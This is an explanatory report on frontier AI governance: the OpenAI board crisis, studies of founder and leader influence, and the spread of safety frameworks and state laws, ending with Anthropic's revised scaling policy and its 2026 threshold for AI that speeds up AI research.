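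Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Both appointments came late Sunday night, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

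On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board, initially with 505 signatures. The count had passed 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They also asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new independent directors, Mobile World Live reported. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

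The other three directors held out on Monday, but Altman returned on the fifth day. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* recounts that two of the three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Taylor, whom the staff had asked for, chaired the board by 2026.

Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the dismissal had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. The directors' discussions began when Sutskever confided his worries. Witnesses' accounts differed from a popular explanation, which was that directors who feared AI had tried to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. People had supplied their own explanations because the board had given no examples.

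Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman. He wrote the board a 52-page document and had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a memo to the directors, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

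The testimony shows that the dismissal had been in preparation for a long time, although it looked impulsive in 2023. Two of the people who signed the letter for Altman's return had earlier discussed getting rid of him. The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Safety was a less direct concern, but a board that cannot trust its chief executive is in a poor position to check his safety decisions. Sutskever also said that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. Still, these witnesses were explaining a failed decision more than two years later, and they had reason to present it as carefully considered.

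### Why the board lost

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone else stay. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, whose work required money and many chips, both of which Microsoft supplied. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports that, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised positions for all OpenAI employees at its new subsidiary.

That promise made the threat believable. An employee who resigns in protest usually risks losing her income and leaving alone. Microsoft's offer protected the employees' income, and the growing list of names showed them how many colleagues would leave too. Other companies also wanted to hire them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described how Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, was competing with Microsoft's Satya Nadella to recruit them.

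The directors therefore had to choose between taking Altman back and governing a company with almost no employees. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He also had a financial stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News. Anyone else with a stake would also have lost money if OpenAI collapsed, so the 747 signatures are a poor measure of affection for Altman.

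The signatures are also an uncertain measure of how many people would have left. Signing was easy, and Altman returned before anyone had to carry out the threat. Microsoft may not have wanted them to carry it out. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were still trying to bring Altman back to OpenAI on Monday, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. Bloomberg attributes his return to the employees' protest, but the investors also wanted him back, and nobody can say whether the staff would have succeeded if the investors had opposed them.

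By this report's rule, the directors were acting as builders, because they governed the company. They dismissed their chief executive, which no outside critic could have done, in a dispute that was largely about his honesty. People nonetheless sometimes describe the episode as a defeat for critics of AI, partly because Toner came from a grantmaker concerned with AI risk.

Outsiders work through different channels than the directors did, so the directors' defeat does not show that outsiders must be weaker still. OpenAI's employees could escape the board's authority by moving to Microsoft, but a law that applied to both companies would still have bound them. The Gender Shades auditors did not need any employee's loyalty to publish an error rate. The defeat is more discouraging for people who rely on safeguards inside a company, such as the ethics board that DeepMind's founders obtained from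 Google, because such a body can overrule management only if enough staff and investors tolerate it.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Google employees had shown in 2018 that staff can also push a company towards restraint. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons.

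The 4,000 signers were only about one in 20 of Google's employees, a far smaller share than at OpenAI, and they were asking the company to turn down business. They probably succeeded because the contract was tiny beside Google's advertising revenue, and because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. OpenAI's staff demanded much more, the removal of the entire board, but they had investors on their side.

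The protest by Google's employees changed which company worked on Project Maven, but it had little visible effect on whether the work happened, since the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025. Staff pressure depends on employees being hard to replace. If Sam Marks of Anthropic is right that employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research, neither protest would be easy to repeat.

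### When a founder dies

Altman was gone for only five days, so his absence doesn't show what a longer one would have done to OpenAI. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) uses founders' deaths as a natural experiment to study what happens to firms that lose a leader permanently.

Becker and Hvide began with 16,127 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007, each with one majority owner and at least one employee. The founders of 205 of these companies died by the end of 2010. Those founders were older and wealthier than the rest, so Becker and Hvide paired each of their companies with one that started in the same year and whose founder had been about equally likely to die, based on the founder's and the company's characteristics at the start. They treated the second company as though its founder had died in the same year as the first company's founder, and compared how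 the two companies changed.

The two groups had performed alike up to the year before the death. Afterwards, sales at the companies that lost a founder were about 51% lower than they would otherwise have been, and assets were 59% lower. The chance of the company still being active fell by 13 percentage points in the first two years and by 14 points in the next three. About 20% of these companies went bankrupt before 2010, compared with 10% of the companies they were paired with. Becker and Hvide found no recovery even after four or five years, though they had expected one after an initial dip.

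These averages count a closed company as having no sales, so they combine companies that failed with companies that shrank. The losses also appeared among companies in the better half of the performance range, at least up to the 90th percentile.

To test whether the upheaval of any sudden death could explain the damage, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who had founded their companies with those of 114 who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm. The researchers detected no effect when a minority owner who worked at the company died.

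Most of these companies were very small, with a median of three employees in the first year. The harm was smaller in larger companies, and Becker and Hvide found none in the largest fifth, which had more than about eight employees. That would make it very hard to apply the result to OpenAI, which had 770 employees.

They later extended the study to almost 1,500 deaths. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* says this version covered 73,000 companies and counted anyone with an initial stake of at least 10% as a founder. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) reports that sales fell by about 60% on average in the larger start-ups. Companies more than eight years old suffered as well. A founder's death also cut a company's chance of reaching the top tenth for sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the average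 company's chance. Of these findings, this one matters most for frontier AI, where a handful of very successful companies do most of the work. However, even a large Norwegian start-up is far smaller than OpenAI.

A start-up may depend on its first employees as well as its founders. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* describes a study of 25,000 American start-ups that lost a founder or an early employee to premature death. These companies also suffered large and lasting losses of revenue, employment and productivity. The sample was more than 100 times the size of Becker and Hvide's first one, so the study could detect effects of early employees that might not have shown up in the Norwegian data.

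*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) seems to contradict all this. Ewens and Marx studied American start-ups funded by venture capital. In a simple comparison, those that replaced a founder did worse than those that did not. They then used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements between 1995 and 2016. These agreements stop employees from leaving for a rival, so changing the laws makes outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one start-up. Among replacements brought about by these legal changes, replacing the founder improved performance.

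Both results can be true because good and bad founders alike die, leaving no time to find a successor, while investors choose which founders to replace and usually have someone in mind. The results therefore give good support to Andreessen's claim that founders are hard to replace, at least in young companies, but much less to his low opinion of professional managers. OpenAI's board was in a worse position than either group of firms, since it chose to remove its leader and then went through two interim replacements in three days.

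Another way to measure leaders' influence is to follow them from one company to the next. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked about 500 top executives through some 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each executive spent at least three years at each of two companies, so a habit that appeared at both might come from the executive rather than the company. Including the executives' identities in the statistical model explained about four percentage points more of the variation in company decisions on average, and 11 points more for the number of acquisitions. An executive in the top quarter raised the return on assets by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much.

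Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured cause and effect, because companies choose their managers. Even the pattern they found may not be real. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and got mostly weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to companies where those managers had never worked, and found "styles" about as strong as those in the real data. The studies of deaths therefore deserve much more weight than Bertrand and Schoar's.

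### Leaders with and without constraints

Studies of national leaders have the advantage of covering much larger institutions than Norwegian start-ups. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may have economic causes. For each country, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after.

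A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so the average change could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. It was in fact almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction. They calculated a ratio, *J*, of the variance of these changes to the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. It was 1.31. On the assumption that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

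θ = √[ (J − 1) σ² / T ]

where σ is the usual size of a country's yearly fluctuations in growth, about six percentage points, and *T* is the five years of the comparison. This gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, enough to make an economy 16% larger after a decade.

The effect came from autocracies, where Jones and Olken estimated it at 2.1 percentage points. China's economy, for example, grew an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death. Autocrats without a political party or a legislature seemed to matter most. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, though their sample may have been too small to show a small one.

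The idea of constraint also applies to companies, although they differ from countries. Zuckerberg, whom nobody can dismiss, resembles an autocrat. On paper, Altman was closer to an elected prime minister whom parliament could remove. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and then had to take him back, so a study that classified companies by their legal rules would have put OpenAI in the wrong group. If leaders matter more when nobody can stop them, Altman's personal influence on OpenAI was probably larger after the crisis than the company's charter would suggest.

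### Who takes the missing person's place

All these studies measure what a company or country loses. A technology's arrival also depends on what everyone else does, and research on scientists gives some idea of that.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Co-authors who worked on similar topics lost more. Co-authors of stars well connected to government funders did not lose more, so what the co-authors lost was apparently the star's ideas rather than help with funding. Without later research, star scientists would look much like the founders in Becker and Hvide's study.

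A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked beyond co-authors to the whole field. It followed the small research fields in which 452 leading life scientists had been active when they died. Papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with similar fields that had not lost a leading scientist, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because outsiders wrote more of the papers to begin with, their increase fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years.

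The newcomers' additional papers were especially likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier work. Most of the newcomers had not been active in the field while the star was alive, and Azoulay and his colleagues suspect they had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A field could therefore produce at least as many papers after losing a scientist who had been invaluable to the people around her.

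Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this to sciences that need enormous capital, such as particle physics. Training a frontier model now needs capital on that scale. A biologist can enter a neighbouring field with a grant and a small laboratory, but nobody can take over from a frontier company without billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the replacement would have to come from a company that already has them.

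The sociologist Robert Merton thought that replacement was the general rule. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) he examined "multiples", discoveries made independently by several people, and "singletons", made by only one. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he thought that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that singletons need explaining more than multiples, which most people regard as curiosities. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922. The theory of multiples is itself something of a multiple because, as Merton (1963) observed, scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all kept noticing the phenomenon.

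Merton argued that when only one person made a discovery, someone else would have made it too but stopped on seeing the result in print. According to the London Review of Books, he found evidence for this in scientists' own behaviour. They hurry to publish because they expect someone to beat them, as Alfred Russel Wallace nearly beat Charles Darwin. This is reasonable evidence that scientists believe they have rivals. But if every discovery by one person counts as a multiple discovery cut short, no discovery could ever disprove the theory. Drago found the same fault in technological determinism.

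Merton's theory also leaves out how much later an inevitable discovery would come without a particular person. The work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished, gives some idea of the delay. Merton took Cavendish's work as support because others later found the same things. But Cavendish worked out the law of electrical force in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb didn't publish it until 1785. Cavendish found what is now called Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm didn't publish it until 1827. If Cavendish had published, the first law could have been known more than a decade earlier and the second nearly half a century earlier.

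For frontier AI in late 2026, the wait looks much shorter. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead represents roughly four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Anthropic's.

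The same article reports that when Epoch AI's staff graded the two models by hand on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on a 100-point scale. Companies that are level on benchmarks may therefore differ more in what their models can usefully do. Even so, if either company had vanished that month, the other would already have had a model of about the same general ability.

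### A firm's loss and a technology's delay

A founder can be vital to a company and still have little effect on when a technology arrives. Suppose the company in the lead would reach some milestone *d* months later without its founder, and its nearest rival is *g* months behind. The world then waits for whichever comes first:

delay to the technology = the smaller of d and g

If losing the founder sets the company back by two years and the rival is four months behind, the technology arrives four months late. The company loses its lead and may not survive, as many of the companies Becker and Hvide studied did not, but its customers can soon buy something similar elsewhere. If the rival is three years behind, the technology arrives two years late, so losing the founder delays the technology as much as it delays the company.

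The gap between rivals, *g*, therefore limits how much a founder can affect timing, but it is hard to observe. A rival may be close behind only because the leader prompted it to move faster, as ChatGPT did with Google, or because it could copy the leader's work. Without the founder, that rival would have been slower and the true gap wider. But when a company fails, its researchers go to work for its competitors, which narrows the gap.

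The four-month lead of 2026 is also no guide to earlier years. When Hassabis was looking for money in 2010, few people were trying to build general intelligence, so the nearest rival may have been years behind. Founders probably had their greatest influence on timing in that period.

This limit applies only to timing, and a founder who barely changes when a technology arrives may still decide who leads its development. OpenAI nearly became an example in November 2023. If the directors had held out and most of the 747 signers had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have lost nearly everything it had. But many of the same people would have kept building language models together, with computers from the same supplier, and might have lost only a few months to the move. The lasting change would have been that researchers who had answered, at least on paper, to a charity's board would have answered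 to Microsoft's shareholders.

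## Safety frameworks, from an evaluator's proposal to state law

A safety framework is a company's published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Eleven more companies had followed by early 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made parts of the idea law. Audits like Gender Shades criticise a product after its release, whereas under a framework the company decides in advance when it will hold a model back. A company can easily promise this while the danger is distant, but it becomes much harder once rivals are close behind.

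### How a framework works

A framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard, and a rule for what the company does if the safeguard is missing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates them with biological weapons. The threshold is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, and the company tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company needs safeguards that prevent users from getting the model's help with such weapons and prevent thieves from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company can't prevent this misuse, it doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security improves.

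Without the rule about missing safeguards, a framework is only a list of precautions. METR thought the rule might have drastic consequences. For instance, safely handling a model that could automate AI research might require scientific advances that nobody could schedule, so the company might have to pause indefinitely.

METR hoped the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who expect catastrophe would get a halt if the tests found something alarming, while people who think the fears are overblown would expect the tests to find nothing and the promise to have little effect. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new.

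It also suggested an exception. A company might in some scenarios carry on building if other developers were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe.

### From METR to Seoul

In September 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. METR credited Paul Christiano, who pioneered RLHF, with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies, and Holden Karnofsky with help on the framing. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its own account, but METR had already been advising several parties, and Anthropic's announcement thanked it for originating the approach. The approach therefore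 came from outside critics, although Christiano had once been a builder and Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board.

Anthropic decided what went into its policy, which defined "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 was stricter and included protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them later.

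Supporters presented such policies as a practical alternative to a general halt. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended them and complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy. METR was more cautious and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023 it edited its post after readers worried that it was offering these as a substitute for regulation.

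OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. Dario Amodei attributes some of the pressure on other companies to competition for recruits. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he recalls asking people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce, but Amodei has an obvious interest in the story and doesn't name a framework that came about this way.

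At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they set. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. Of the other six, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing.

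Ten out of sixteen companies is a fair result for a promise with no penalty. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published their frameworks around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the summit at least determined when they published. But the promise let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could comply with a very permissive policy.

### What became law

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to make safety frameworks a legal requirement with his bill SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties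 or $500 million in damage.

The sponsors were outside groups, including the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if the legislature changed it. The company wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than enforce standards beforehand. In August Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to the state, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

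The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency.

Wiener's second attempt followed that advice. The main duties in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who act as whistleblowers. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Industry associations opposed it, and OpenAI wanted companies to be able to comply by following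 federal or European rules instead. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill never contained SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act did at first contain a ban on release. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the act, and the legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors opposed it, and the industry later spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language modelled on SB 53. The change removed the ban. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers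 to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The audits begin in 2028.

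The European Union went further than any state in one respect. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Companies that sign its safety chapter must maintain a framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This last requirement preserves the restraint, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself. Rights groups complained that the drafters had moved harms such as large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every company must assess. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety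 chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code.

In all three American states, outside groups and legislators asked for restraint or audits as well as disclosure, but only disclosure survived in every state. One reason is that companies were already doing it. A company that publishes a framework voluntarily loses little when a law requires one, and gains if the law also covers competitors that don't. METR predicted in 2023 that voluntary policies would provide practice for regulation, and Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that frameworks did become a foundation for these laws. But the voluntary policies may also have limited what the laws require, because legislators who copy what companies already do will seldom demand anything that companies find burdensome.

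SB 53 is stronger than a pure disclosure law because California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also choose which promises go into the document the law covers. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), calls this framework weaker than the company's voluntary policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

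Federal law may still override state law. Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress, and it leaked in autumn 2026. Calvin objected that the bill would pre-empt significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than a rival federal bill and weaker in others, and doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing. That November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, he presented them as a minimum and opposed broad pre-emption.

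### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that wording. Karnofsky, who had helped frame METR's proposal as an outsider before joining Anthropic, led the rewrite.

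The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic concedes in the current text of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would one day be a mistake.

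A further reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to take to governments and rivals, but this did not happen.

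The other reason was that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which rates security from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

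Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold forces a company into a costly pause, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed. There was some sign of this problem in the weeks before the change. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the level at which it could replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already topped out most of the relevant tests. A company shouldn't have to decide whether to halt its main business by polling 16 of its own staff, which supports Anthropic's complaint about thresholds but could equally support giving the decision to somebody outside.

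### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The existing ASL-3 protections remain in the company's own plans. Security against theft by states, roughly RAND's SL4, is now an industry recommendation.

In place of the pause, Anthropic added three transparency measures. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic also issues a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public can't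 judge the conclusions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

Some conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, which took effect on 8 July. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

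Neither condition is close to being met. OpenAI's best public model roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so Anthropic has no clear lead, and there is no strong evidence that every rival can contain a catastrophe. The promises therefore apply if Anthropic is far ahead or if its rivals are all careful, but not in a close race between companies that aren't careful enough, which is the case that worries most critics. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it has made clear since April that it remains free to do so.

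### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views, Karnofsky points to this language but accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments.

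Many people got that impression, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its promises. That is the right question about influence, because a promise can change what others do before anyone has to keep it. Researchers may have joined the company because of it, and other developers modelled their frameworks on it. If Amodei is right that recruits influenced rival companies, Anthropic has given up the pause commitment but kept the effects it had.

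Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise that nobody will follow. They also value the new reports, because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it was proceeding. They still worry about losing a signal to governments, which would have to notice if a leading company stopped work because its own model was too dangerous. A long document that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway would not get the same reaction.

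They also argue, and Anthropic will find this hard to answer, that if the real obstacle is that no company can safely act alone, then the company's own reasoning calls for strong regulation. Its lobbying seemed to them to fall short of that. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but a year earlier it had asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, when California was close to imposing the same duties on all its main competitors.

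The Future of Life Institute found in its index that other companies had also loosened their promises to pause. Critics had given the companies a common form for their promises but had no way to make the companies keep them.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy soon faced a serious test. One of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, can be reached in two ways. The first is for models to become able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

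Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. Its example starts with a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective scale of training by

3 × 3 = 9

At 9-fold growth a year, two years bring an 81-fold increase, so progress has doubled if a single year brings that much. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress.

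Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady because something else was slowing down. The change is defensible, since the threshold is supposed to detect a runaway process, but it also made the threshold harder to reach shortly before the company had to report on it. Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

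In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version and other internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In a wider study published at the same time, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in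 2027* (2026). With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing, so the result of a rule that relies on it depends on who makes the judgement.

On 10 November, Anthropic then stated that it had itself met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statement was in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The day before, Anthropic had reported with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about a trend.

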